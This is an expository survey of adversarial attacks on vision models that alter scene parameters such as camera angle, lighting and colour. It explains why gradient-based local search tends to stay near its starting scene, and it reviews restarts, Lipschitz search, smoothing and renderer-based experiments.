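# Gradient and local search for failures of vision models in viewpoint, colour and other scene parameters, and why it stays near its starting point

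## Attacking the scene instead of the pixels

A vision model takes a picture and returns an answer about it, such as the label "school bus". Researchers test such models by searching for pictures that the models get wrong, and one family of tests does this by changing the scene in the picture. The tester may move the camera, turn the object, dim the light or shift the colours with a filter, and a few numbers describe each change. If the tester can compute how the model's error responds to small changes in those numbers, the search can keep adjusting them in the direction that increases the error until the model fails. Since the late 2010s, several groups have searched in this way, and others have compared this method with random, evolutionary and learned searches. A recurring difficulty is that small steps tend to keep the search close to its starting scene, so it may miss failures in scenes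 that look very different.

### The attack on pixels

The method grew out of attacks that alter pixel values directly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found tiny changes that made a network misclassify pictures it had classified correctly. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. With AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and a person could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals.

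Later work mostly turned the problem round: fix the size of the change in advance, then make the error as large as possible. Let x be the picture, y its true label, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the model becomes more wrong. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that f gives to y, so that a probability of 0.90 means a loss of 0.105 and a probability of 0.50 a loss of 0.693. The attacker picks a change δ to solve

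maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖∞, the maximum norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value and ε is the bound. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for this particular bound. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard all finer differences, so a sensible classifier should not react to a change below that precision. They also explained why so little is enough. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changes of size ε that all push the same way add up to ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed.

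Their attack took a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took many smaller steps. After each step, a projection moved any pixel that had gone past the bound back to it. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, although the attacker climbs the loss. It remains a standard strong attack, but *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that it can need thousands of iterations to estimate a model's robustness accurately.

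### The picture as a function of the scene

In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) objected that this kind of pixel noise doesn't correspond to anything that happens in front of a camera. They proposed perturbing and bounding the physical quantities that determine pixel values instead, since pixels are measurements of light that has interacted with the surfaces in a scene.

In symbols, x = r(s). The list s holds the scene parameters, and r is the process that turns them into a picture. Often r is a renderer, a program that draws a three-dimensional scene. Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Rendering*, sort its inputs into shape, material, camera and lighting parameters. But r can equally be an edit to an existing photograph, with s holding a rotation angle or a colour shift. Whatever the attacker leaves alone, such as the shape of the bus, counts as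 part of r. The attack becomes

maximise L(f(r(s)), y) over s in S

where S is the allowed set of parameter values. This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker names the wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead.

The list s is usually short. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an object's position and rotation with six numbers. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) uses ten numbers for the camera (one for the field of view and three each for its position, the point it looks at and its upward direction). Each light adds eleven, so scenes with one to four lights have 21 to 54 numbers. By comparison, Inception-v3, the classifier that Alcorn and colleagues attacked, takes 268,203 pixel values.

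Even among attacks that change the scene, only a minority change so few numbers. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks that use differentiable renderers and counts 15 papers that alter surface texture, 7 that alter geometry, 5 that alter pose, 2 that alter lighting and 1 that alters the camera. A texture is an image wrapped around an object, so altering it is much like attacking pixels.

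To climb the loss, the attacker needs its slope with respect to each parameter. The parameter acts on the loss only through the picture, so the chain rule of calculus gives

∂L/∂sⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂sⱼ)

The first factor is the change in the loss when pixel value i rises slightly. Pixel attacks use the same quantity, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels. The second factor is the change in pixel value i when parameter j changes slightly, which depends on the renderer, not the classifier. The sum runs over every pixel value because turning the camera changes them all at once, and some of their effects on the loss cancel. A scene attacker can't choose each pixel's change separately, as a pixel attacker can, and has to accept the whole pattern of changes that the parameter produces.

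When a scene parameter affects the pixels through intermediate steps, the chain rule adds a factor for each step. To bend a surface, Liu and colleagues multiplied three derivatives: that of the loss with respect to the pixels, that of the pixels with respect to the surface normals (the directions the surface faces), and that of the normals with respect to the surface's vertices.

### Two ways to obtain the slope

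The direct way to get ∂x/∂s is to use a differentiable renderer, which returns it along with the picture. Kato and colleagues explain that ordinary rendering includes a step with no useful derivative. Most programs build objects from triangles, and for each pixel they first select the nearest triangle that covers it and then compute a colour. The colour calculation is smooth, but the selection jumps from one triangle to another. If a white triangle is in front of black ones, a pixel inside it stays white when one of its corners moves slightly, so the computed slope is zero, even though a larger move would uncover a black triangle and turn the pixel black. Moving a camera or an object causes such changes along every outline.

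Some renderers therefore draw the normal picture but use approximate gradients when working back from the picture to the scene. The errors in these gradients can mislead a search. Other renderers soften the triangles' edges so that the picture itself changes gradually. Physically based methods can treat the edges more exactly, though one that Kato and colleagues review takes between a few seconds and tens of seconds to compute the gradients for a single image.

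The second route treats renderer and model as one sealed box. Raise the parameter a little, lower it a little, and compare the two losses:

∂L/∂sⱼ ≈ [L(sⱼ + h/2) − L(sⱼ − h/2)] / h

This is a central finite difference, and it requires two renders and two runs of the model for each parameter at each step. If the spacing h is very small, rounding in the image outweighs the difference, and if h is large, the estimate averages over bumps in the loss. Alcorn and colleagues used h = 0.001. They stored each of their three rotation angles as a cosine and a sine, so that 359° and 1° would be close together, which brought the total to nine numbers. That makes 18 renders a step and 1,800 over a run of 100 steps. This was manageable because their ordinary renderer ran several orders of magnitude faster than their differentiable one.

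The same method is almost unworkable for pixels. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated that one full gradient for Inception-v3 would take 536,406 evaluations of the model, and updated small batches of pixels instead. Another way to reduce the number of evaluations, which *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes as widely used, is to shift all coordinates at once along a random direction and measure the loss before and after. This takes two evaluations regardless of the number of coordinates, but the estimate is noisy.

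In an example with invented numbers, a camera looks at the side of a bus from 20° above the horizontal, and this elevation is the only parameter. The attacker renders the bus at 21° and 19°, h = 2° apart. The model gives "bus" a probability of 0.86 at 21° and 0.90 at 19°, so the losses are 0.151 and 0.105, and the slope is (0.151 − 0.105) / 2 = 0.023 per degree. The loss rises with elevation, so a step size of 200 moves the camera up by 200 × 0.023 = 4.6°, to 24.6°. If the allowed range S had ended at 22°, the projection would have set the camera to 22°.

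The chain rule gives the same slope by combining how each pixel changes with elevation and how the loss changes with each pixel. Suppose only two pixels matter. One degree of elevation brightens the first by 0.05 and the second by 0.01. The loss rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness in the first pixel and falls by 0.2 per unit in the second. The slope is therefore 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.023 per degree.

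### Searching with and without a gradient

Projected gradient ascent repeats this step from the point where the last one ended. It is a local search because each new trial lies near the current point. A global search can place its next trial anywhere in S.

The simplest global method is random search. In each iteration, Alcorn and colleagues drew a pose uniformly from the allowed ranges, ignoring earlier results. The chance that a single draw hits a given set of failures equals the share of S that the set fills. If the share is 5%, 59 draws give a 95% chance of at least one hit. If it is 0.01%, about 30,000 draws are needed for the same chance.

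Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced parameter values instead of sampling them at random. Searching one angle at one-degree intervals takes 360 renders and misses few failures. But each added parameter multiplies the number of renders. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) includes a search over nine scene parameters with 100 settings each, for which a full grid would need 10¹⁸ renders.

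Restarts are a compromise in which the local search is run again from other starting points and the best result is kept. In pixel attacks the new starting points usually stay close to the original picture. For example, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) draws them from a sphere around it whose radius is half the size of the smallest successful change so far. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points inside the allowed ball around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many widely spread maxima with nearly the same loss, so the starting point within the ball may matter little for a pixel attack. That evidence comes from small balls around single images, and it gives no reason to expect the same of a camera that can move all the way round an object.

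"Gradient-based" describes the information a search uses, while "local" describes where its next trial can lie. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* also covers attacks that try a small random step and keep it only if the loss moves the right way. These attacks estimate no gradient but are as local as gradient ascent. Conversely, gradient ascent with restarts spread over all of S is a global search made of local runs. So if a gradient search misses a failure that random sampling finds, the cause may not be its use of the gradient, since a search that takes small steps under another rule might also have missed it.

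A pixel attack naturally starts from the unaltered picture, where δ = 0. Shu and colleagues observe that scene parameters typically have no such canonical value, and they conclude that a search should begin with the whole of S. The problem doesn't require an attacker to start from a familiar view.

### Fair tests and distant failures

In a pixel attack, the bound ε also keeps the label correct, because a change too small to see cannot turn a bus into something else. A scene attack has no such guarantee. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish two rules an attacker might face: the altered input must be indistinguishable from the original, or it may differ in any way that preserves the content. Their example of the second rule is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic filter. The viewers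 don't mind an obvious crop as long as they can follow the fight.

Scene attacks belong under the second rule. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about the pose attack of Alcorn and colleagues, in which the attacker may turn the object to any pose, so the picture can change greatly. Liu and colleagues show renders that still look natural after changes to lighting and shape altered some pixel values by about 0.82, while a pixel attack of the same size made the image look unrealistic.

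Whether the test is fair depends on the choice of S. Shu and colleagues require that people would still give the object its true label at every s in S. This is hard to guarantee, because limits on each parameter separately do not exclude bad combinations. People may recognise a bus in dim light or at a distance, but not when it is both dimly lit and far away. Alcorn and colleagues kept the centre of the object inside the camera's view, but still conceded that assigning a class to an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task. If people cannot name the object either, a wrong label is poor evidence against the model, so an S that is too broad will inflate the count of failures.

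Suppose the camera in the bus example can move from directly above (+90°) through the side view (0°) to directly below (−90°), and that people recognise the bus throughout. Suppose also that the model is wrong between 30° and 45° and everywhere below −55°, and right at all other elevations. Each of these two ranges is a failure region, a connected set of parameter values at which the model is wrong. The view from below is a distant failure because 75° of correct answers separate it from the starting view at 20°. "Distant" is relative to the search's step size, since some correct answers separate any correctly classified start from any failure. With steps of four or five degrees, the upper region is a few steps away. The step worked out above went upward, so a search that continued in that direction would find a genuine failure near 30°, and the attacker could stop there without testing any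 view from below.

The number of regions also depends on which parameters may vary. Two ranges of elevation that look separate when only elevation varies may belong to one region when the camera can also move closer, because a path of misclassified close-up views could connect them.

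## Why a gradient search stays near its starting point

Shu and colleagues say pixel attacks stay local because they start from a "canonical" point, the unaltered picture. In their account, nearly every attack algorithm follows the gradient from there, so it tries only slight variations on one photograph. They propose instead an examiner, a program that chooses each new scene from the whole of S based on the model's earlier outputs. They add that earlier attacks with renderers also started from one specific configuration. That isn't quite true of the pose attack by Alcorn and colleagues, whose random search drew each pose independently from the full range.

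The choice of starting point can't fully explain why a search stays nearby, even when the search is over pixels. Mądry and colleagues started their runs at random points instead of at zero, but the bound still kept every run inside the small ball around the picture. A search can stay near its start for six different reasons, and a remedy for one often has no effect on another.

### A viewing angle with two valleys

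Consider an invented example in which a camera circles a bus at a fixed height and the only parameter is its angle, from 0° to 360°. Let the margin be the model's score for "bus" minus its highest score for any other label. The model is wrong when the margin is negative, so lowering the margin serves the same purpose for an attacker as raising the loss.

The margin is 0.56 at the starting view, 0°. It falls to 0.50 at 30° and then rises to 0.76 at 160°. It drops to −0.24 at 210°, climbs back to 0.76 at 260°, and declines to 0.56 at 360°, which is the starting view again. Between these points the margin changes linearly, by 0.02 per degree from 160° to 260° and by 0.002 per degree elsewhere. The model fails between 198° and 222°.

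A search that moves 5° at a time, always in the direction that lowers the margin, goes from 0° to 30° in six steps. It stops there because the margin rises on both sides. It has lowered the margin by only 0.06 and found no failure. The nearest failure is 138° from the starting view in the opposite direction, and to reach it the search would have to pass through views where the margin rises to 0.76.

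The same search reaches the failure within eight steps from any starting angle between 160° and 260°. Those 100° are the basin of the minimum at 210°, and the other 260° are the basin of the harmless minimum at 30°. A local search can reach the global optimum only if it starts in that optimum's basin, as *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (2026) notes in defining the term.

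### Six causes and their remedies

The tester may have limited how far the viewpoint can change. If S allows only 30° either way, the failure lies outside it and no search can return it. A penalty on the size of the change can have the same effect. If the tester adds 0.006 to the margin for every degree of distance from the start, the total is 0.56 at 0° but 0.66 at the lowest point of the failure, 150° away (−0.24 + 0.006 × 150). Even a perfect global search would then return the starting view. Because the problem as set rules the failure out, only a wider S or a smaller penalty helps.

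The search may also stop at the first failure it finds, as it could near 30° in the earlier elevation example. One failure is enough to prove that the model can fail, but a tester who wants the worst failure, or all of them, has to let the search continue. The tester usually also has to restart it from a different point, since further descent only leads to the bottom of the same valley.

A step budget also limits the search, which cannot travel further than the sum of its step lengths. Twenty steps of 5° cover at most 100°, so they cannot reach a failure 138° away, even with no dip to trap the search. If the first step is 5° and each later one is half as long as the one before, the search stays within 10° of its start, no matter how many steps it takes. Longer steps, or more steps of a fixed length, let the search travel further, but a step longer than the width of the failure region can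 jump over it.

In the bus example, extra steps would not help because the search is at a local optimum. A local optimum stops any method that accepts only nearby improvements, whether or not it uses gradients. A gradient search also stops on a flat stretch, where it has no slope to follow. For example, if an object's shadow falls outside the picture, moving the lamp slightly may change no pixels. The exact slope is then zero, although a larger move would bring the shadow into view. *Plateau-reduced Differentiable Path Tracing* (2022) reports that two differentiable renderers, Mitsuba and Redner, failed on a task involving a shadow, even though Redner accounts for edges when it computes derivatives. The paper's method, designed to reduce flat stretches, recovered the correct scene parameters. Other remedies are restarting the search from new points and occasionally making large moves.

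The gradient may also be wrong, as it can be in renderers that only approximate it at outlines. A more accurate gradient fixes this. To check for the problem, one can compare the gradient with finite differences on the ordinary renderer, or run a gradient-free local search from the same start. If that search stops in the same place, the gradient was probably not the cause.

Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, examined whether gradient attacks failed because of wrong gradients or a difficult landscape. In the system they tested, a network finds the four corners of a runway in a picture, and a geometric solver uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. Gradient attacks on the camera's roll angle and the picture's contrast often did worse than random sampling. These attacks needed a differentiable solver in place of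 the usual one, so Theau and Ducoffe compared the two on 1,000 images. With the network's corner predictions, the median error was 6.8% for the differentiable solver and 5.9% for the usual one, and they concluded that the difficult landscape caused the failures. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it checks the positions that the solvers return but not their gradients. The differentiable solver also had a mean absolute error of 58.6%, which they attributed to severe outliers, and attackers look for such cases.

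The remaining cause, which Shu and colleagues name, is the choice of starting point. Of the causes discussed so far, it matters mainly in combination with local optima, because on a landscape with a single basin, a search with enough steps would reach the bottom from anywhere. Spreading the starts over all of S would address it. Shu and colleagues' examiner goes further, because it also needs no gradient and can place any trial far from the last. Since it removes several causes at once, we cannot tell from the failures it found (described in a later section) which cause had limited the earlier attacks. Shu and colleagues also did not run a gradient attack for comparison.

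### The price of random starts and grids

In the bus example, a random start lands in the right basin with probability 100/360, or about 28%. With ten independent starts, at least one succeeds about 96% of the time. Random sampling without descent has to hit the 24° failure region itself, which a single draw does about 7% of the time. Descent thus widens the target from 24° to 100°, but each run takes multiple renders.

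Suppose the scene has six such angles. The model fails only if every angle lies in its own 24° range, and descent finds a failure only if every angle starts in its own 100° basin. One random start then succeeds with probability (100/360)⁶, about 1 in 2,200. The table compares this with random sampling and with a grid of points 5° apart.

| Angles | Chance that one start succeeds | Starts for a 95% chance | Random renders for a 95% chance | Points in a 5° grid |
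|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 10 | 44 | 72 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 139 | about 10,100 | 373,248 |
| 6 | 0.046% | about 6,500 | about 34 million | about 139 billion |

Each run takes at most 26 steps, and with finite differences each step needs two renders per angle. For one angle, ten runs could use 520 renders, which is more than either the grid or random sampling needs. For three angles, descent needs up to about 22,000 renders, roughly twice as many as random sampling. For six angles, it needs at most about 2 million, compared with 34 million for random sampling. In this example, descent starts to need fewer renders than random sampling somewhere between three and six angles, provided that the starts are spread over the whole range.

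A 5° grid is finer than a region 24° wide requires, but the tester doesn't know the width in advance, and finer grids soon become impractical. Yuille and Liu (2018) calculated in *Deep Nets* that a renderer with 13 parameters and 1,000 values for each can produce 10³⁹ different images. The two, who later co-wrote the examiner paper, also called for adversarial attacks that include "non-local structure".

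The six-angle figures depend on the assumption that the model fails only when all six angles have bad values at once. If one bad angle were enough, extra angles would make failures easier to find, and a single descent from a random start would find one about 86% of the time.

### Why staying close costs little in pixel space

Pixel attacks succeed while staying within a tiny neighbourhood of one picture, so locality can't be a great handicap for them. Goodfellow and colleagues described how small changes add up in a linear model, which explains why. If the score for the correct label is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights wᵢ, the attacker lowers it most by moving each pixel by the full allowed amount, ε, against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε·Σᵢ|wᵢ|. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.001 and ε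 is 8/255, or about 0.03, the score falls by about 4.7, although no pixel changes by more than about 3% of its range.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large and a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, the score typically changes by about 0.012, which is smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 390. With the gradient, the attacker can choose the direction of each change so that all the small effects add up. With six parameters the factor is √6, or about 2.4, so random guessing is much closer to the gradient in effect.

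For logistic regression, a classifier that uses a weighted sum, the sign step gives the worst possible change within the bound. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. In a deep network the score is only approximately linear near a given picture, but the same single step made one misclassify 89.4% of digits.

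A pixel attacker also loses little by settling for the first good local maximum, since the maxima that Mądry and colleagues reached from different restarts had nearly the same loss. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball and nearly at right angles to one another. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Mądry and colleagues concluded that other gradient-based attacks would be unlikely to find much better maxima, though they allowed that isolated higher ones might exist. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, however, most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained to resist attacks.

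With only a few scene parameters, small effects cannot add up as much. At the starting view of the bus, the margin is 0.56 and falls by 0.002 per degree. Six angles with that slope, each moved by 30° in its best direction, would together lower the margin by 0.36, leaving it at 0.20. Changing one angle alters many pixels at once, so its slope can be steep, though some of the effects cancel. If the local slopes are too shallow to produce a failure, any failure must lie elsewhere in S, and which basin the search is in then matters a great deal.

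### What restarts guarantee

*Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms* (György and Kocsis, 2014) considers a continuous function over a bounded range of parameters. If local searches start from uniformly random points, the best value found converges to the global maximum with probability 1 as the number of starts grows without limit. This guarantee doesn't depend on the local search, because the best value among the random starting points alone would also converge to the maximum.

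Their more useful result concerns a strategy that keeps several runs going at once and gives the next steps to those that could still turn out best. They prove that it needs at most a quadratic increase in evaluations over a single search that starts in the right basin. If that search needed 100 evaluations, the strategy might need on the order of 10,000. In their experiments the increase was only logarithmic. The bound is asymptotic, however, and a run still has to start in a basin that fills one part in 2,200 of S before any such strategy can exploit it.

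Restarts help most when local optima differ widely in value, as the dip at 0.50 and the failure at −0.24 do in the bus example. *Iterated Local Search* describes the opposite situation in large optimisation problems. As the problem grows, the results of separate local searches cluster more tightly around one value, so a new start hardly ever does noticeably better, even though much better solutions exist. The similar maxima in pixel space therefore call for caution, because 100,000 restarts might give the same results whether or not a much higher maximum existed.

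### What Lipschitz search guarantees

A different family of methods assumes a speed limit on the function. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant k if its values at two points never differ by more than k times the distance between the points. One render then yields information about a whole neighbourhood:

margin(θ) ≥ margin(θᵢ) − k·|θ − θᵢ|

In the bus example k is 0.02 per degree. A margin of 0.56 at 0° means the model cannot fail within 0.56 / 0.02 = 28° of that view. If the tester renders views 50° apart, these ranges overlap, and the renders at 0°, 50°, 100° and 150° together rule out failures up to 187°. The model fails on the fifth render, at 200°. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses the same kind of bound in proofs that a projective distortion of an image cannot change a network's output.

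The method depends on a correct value of k. A tester who took k to be 0.01 would conclude from the render at 150°, where the margin is 0.74, that the model is right everywhere from there to 224°, even though that range contains the entire failure region.

Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, prove that a method certain to approach the maximum of every Lipschitz function must eventually cover the whole search space S. If the Lipschitz constant k is unknown, no finite number of evaluations limits the possible error. If k is known, the worst-case error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of evaluations and d the number of parameters. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as many evaluations with three parameters and 64 times as many with six. Their algorithm, LIPO, draws points at random but evaluates only those that could still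 beat the best value so far. For the same number of evaluations, it is at least as likely as pure random search to reach any given value, and it can be far faster when the function falls away sharply around a single maximum.

DIRECT, an older algorithm, does not need to know k. It divides S into boxes, evaluates the centre of each, and next divides the boxes that look most promising for some possible value of k. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses DIRECT in a tool called GeoRobust, which searches for the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling of a photograph. If the objective is continuous, the search comes within a small tolerance of the global worst case after a finite number of queries. With n parameters and at most D cuts into thirds along each, it can take as many as 3^(nD) queries, which Wang and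 colleagues equate with a grid search. For three parameters and four cuts along each, that is 531,441 queries.

Theau and Ducoffe applied GeoRobust to their landing system. Their guarantee holds only if the network selects the same candidate runway throughout S, because switching to another candidate can make the position error jump. They also report that the search pruned more than 80% of S within ten iterations. That figure should be treated with caution, because a box that the search passes over in one iteration may still contain the worst case. In the proof that Wang and colleagues rely on, the algorithm eventually divides every box.

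### What smoothing guarantees

Smoothing changes the landscape instead of the search. *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (2026) defines the smoothed version of a function f as

F_σ(s) = E[f(s + σz)]

where z is random noise from a standard normal distribution, E is the average over that noise and σ sets the width of the blur. A wide blur can erase small dips. The search finds the minimum of the blurred function and follows it as σ shrinks towards zero and the original landscape returns.

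This works in the bus example. With σ = 90°, the blurred margin has a single minimum, at 210°, and descending to it leads the search to the failure. But if the steep valley were just as deep and only 20° wide instead of 100°, it would contribute so little to the average that the single minimum would lie at 30°, and the search would end in the harmless dip.

*On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (2015) gives conditions that exclude such cases. Whenever the blur's width halves from δ to δ/2, the new minimum must lie within δ/2 of the old one. The blurred function must also be strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped) within 3δ of its minimum. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) relaxes these conditions, but a tester still can't usually check them without already knowing the landscape.

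Without conditions of this sort, many smoothing methods have no stronger guarantee than ordinary gradient descent. *Global Optimization with A Power-Transformed Objective and Gaussian Smoothing* (2024) notes that a faster variant, which updates the position and width of the blur together, is guaranteed only to approach a local optimum. The paper instead transforms the objective before blurring it, so that the highest peak dominates the average. *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026) credits this line of work with the first guarantee of global optimality for Gaussian smoothing. The number of iterations grows as d⁴/ε², where ε is now the tolerated error. Going from three parameters to six multiplies it by 16, which is far less than the growth of a grid, but the formula omits constant factors, so it can't be used to predict how many renders a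 particular scene will need.

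## Small changes to rendered objects

Some of the first attacks through a renderer looked for scene changes too small for a person to notice. This requirement came from pixel attacks, and it limited in advance how far the search could go. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, asked whether networks that fail under tiny pixel changes also fail under tiny changes in light, material or position. For several kinds of change, most of their attacks failed. The conclusions we can draw about the networks from these results depend on which scenes the search could reach.

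### A renderer in front of the classifier

Zeng and colleagues placed a renderer before a classifier and adjusted the renderer's inputs to lower the probability of the true label. They used two renderers with different parameters. One was differentiable and took surface normals (an image with two angles per pixel), illumination (a map of how much light arrives from each direction) and material (numbers describing how the surface reflects light). The camera and the object's position stayed fixed.

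The objects came from 55 categories of ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional models. Zeng and colleagues trained two classifiers, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-34, on renders of these objects. They then attacked 233 pictures that both networks labelled correctly. They chose these from the pictures on which ResNet-34 was most confident, so the set was probably harder to attack than an average one. The attack ran for at most 120 steps and used only the sign of each slope, not its size.

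To compare attacks on different inputs, they measured how much the picture changed:

p = √( (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖Δyᵢ‖² )

N is the number of pixels and Δyᵢ is the change in the three colour values of pixel i, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues call p the perceptibility. If every colour value in an 8-bit picture changes by one level out of 256, p is about 0.0068. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the perceptibility of the changes.

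| Input changed | AlexNet: success | AlexNet: p | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 0.0057 | 99.57% | 0.0051 |
| Surface normals | 89.27% | 0.0108 | 88.41% | 0.0093 |
| Illumination | 29.61% | 0.0258 | 14.16% | 0.0293 |
| Material | 18.88% | 0.0258 | 3.43% | 0.0552 |
| All three scene inputs | 94.42% | 0.0181 | 94.85% | 0.0164 |

For ResNet-34, the material attack worked on only 8 of the 233 pictures. It changed colour values by about eight levels each, compared with less than one for the pixel attack.

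Attacks succeed more often when each number they change affects fewer pixels. The surface normals of a 448 by 448 pixel image, the size used here, consist of 401,408 numbers, each affecting little more than one pixel. Attacking the normals is therefore close to attacking the pixels themselves, and many small effects can add up in both cases. A change in lighting or material alters many pixels together. Zeng and colleagues give the same explanation.

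Zeng and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, starting from a picture that a pixel attack had already altered and looking for normals, lighting and material that would reproduce it. They tried two optimisers at three learning rates, but for AlexNet the distance between the render and the altered picture hardly fell. The wrong label survived in only 8 cases, and in most of the others the network predicted the true label again. They say that such a scene may not exist, or that their optimisers may have failed to find it.

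### What stopped the gradient attacks

After every step with the differentiable renderer, the program limited each pixel to within 18 levels of its original value. Each step changed a normal by 0.004 and a lighting or material value by 0.003, so 120 steps in one direction add up to 0.48 and 0.36. The optimiser also used momentum, which adds nine-tenths of the previous step to the next one, so the same 120 steps can add up to almost ten times as much, about 4.4 and 3.3.

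The step budget alone would therefore have allowed large changes, but the pixel limit did not. Moving a lamp from one side of an object to the other would change many pixels by far more than 18 levels, so the classifier could never receive an unaltered image of such a scene.

However, few runs reached that limit. With ResNet-34, the program cut back an average of 6.3 pixels for attacks on normals, 1.6 for lighting and none for material, out of 200,704 in the picture. Most failed runs must instead have used up their 120 steps or reached a local optimum. The loss curves for lighting and material fell much more slowly than those for pixels, which suggests that more steps might have helped. Zeng and colleagues say a more powerful optimiser might find more failures.

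### How far the Blender search could go

The second renderer was Blender, an open-source program that draws more realistic pictures but returns no gradients. The search had 14 parameters: five for the lighting and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. Zeng and colleagues estimated the gradient for each parameter by finite differences, following the ZOO attack, and passed the estimates to the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a step is about as long as the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small.

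They attacked 102 pictures, two from each of 51 categories, again choosing those classified correctly with the highest confidence. The scene attack fooled AlexNet on 14 of them and ResNet-34 on 6. With the same number of steps, the pixel attack fooled AlexNet on 99 and ResNet-34 on all 102.

The learning rate was 0.002, with at most 500 steps for AlexNet and 200 for ResNet-34. A parameter that moves in the same direction at every step can therefore change by about 1 unit in the AlexNet runs and 0.4 in the ResNet-34 runs. Blender measures rotation in radians by default, so for rotations these limits are about 57° and 23°. Turning an object by 180° would take about 1,570 steps. Because the step limits differ, the counts of 14 and 6 don't show which network is more robust.

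The objective kept the search closer still. It added a penalty for visible change:

minimise L(s) + λ·‖r(s) − r(s₀)‖², with λ = 0.1

Here s₀ is the starting scene and L is the probability of the true label. The squared norm is the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values. L can fall by at most 1, but the penalty exceeds 1 once that sum passes 10. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, this happens when each colour value changes by about two levels.

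Suppose the object fills a fifth of such a picture, and a new pose changes each of its colour values by 0.3. About 30,100 values change, each adding 0.09 to the sum, so the penalty is about 271. A failure can gain at most 1, too little to offset that penalty. Zeng and colleagues' curves for these runs plot differences in log-probability, so the search may have used that scale instead. A failure can gain more than 1 on that scale, but even if the network gave the true label odds of a billion to one, removing that advantage would gain only 20.7.

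The penalty therefore excludes all failures that look clearly different from the starting picture, so even a perfect global search would miss them. The 6 successes in 102 attempts support Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that barely visible scene changes fool a network less often than barely visible pixel changes, but they are no evidence about whether the network fails in scenes very different from the starting one.

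Ordinary test results from the same experiment suggest that failures were common elsewhere. Blender rendered the objects from directions spread over half a circle, and ResNet-34 labelled only 68.88% of the unattacked test renders correctly. Most of those renders show other objects, so they don't prove that the 102 attacked objects fail from other angles, but a tester could have checked by turning each object and rendering it again.

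Zeng and colleagues argue that a limit on pixel changes also keeps the scene parameters close to their starting values, because the renderer is continuous. But continuity guarantees only that a small enough change in the scene gives a small change in the picture, not the reverse. A plain bottle looks the same after half a turn, so its rotation can change a great deal without changing the pixels. They measured pixels because colour, position and brightness have different units, and no single bound obviously suits all of them.

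With so few parameters, they could also see what caused a failure. They switched the four groups (lighting, rotation, position and colour) on and off in all 16 combinations. In one case the effects of colour and rotation roughly added up. In another, rotation did little by itself. Combined with a colour change, it lowered the network's confidence by a further 26 percentage points, so testing one parameter at a time would have missed that failure.

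### Questions about coloured objects

Zeng and colleagues repeated the attacks on a model that answers questions about pictures. The pictures came from CLEVR, which generates scenes of simple objects and questions about them, such as how many objects have a certain colour. The model turns each question into a short series of steps and applies them to the picture. Zeng and colleagues chose 100 pictures for which the model had answered every question correctly.

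With the differentiable renderer, the results resembled those for classification. Pixel attacks succeeded 96.33% of the time, attacks on normals 83.67%, on lighting 48.67% and on material 8.33%. Attacks that changed normals, lighting and material together succeeded 90.67% of the time. Some of the new answers did not fit the question. For example, the model answered "no" when asked about an object's shape.

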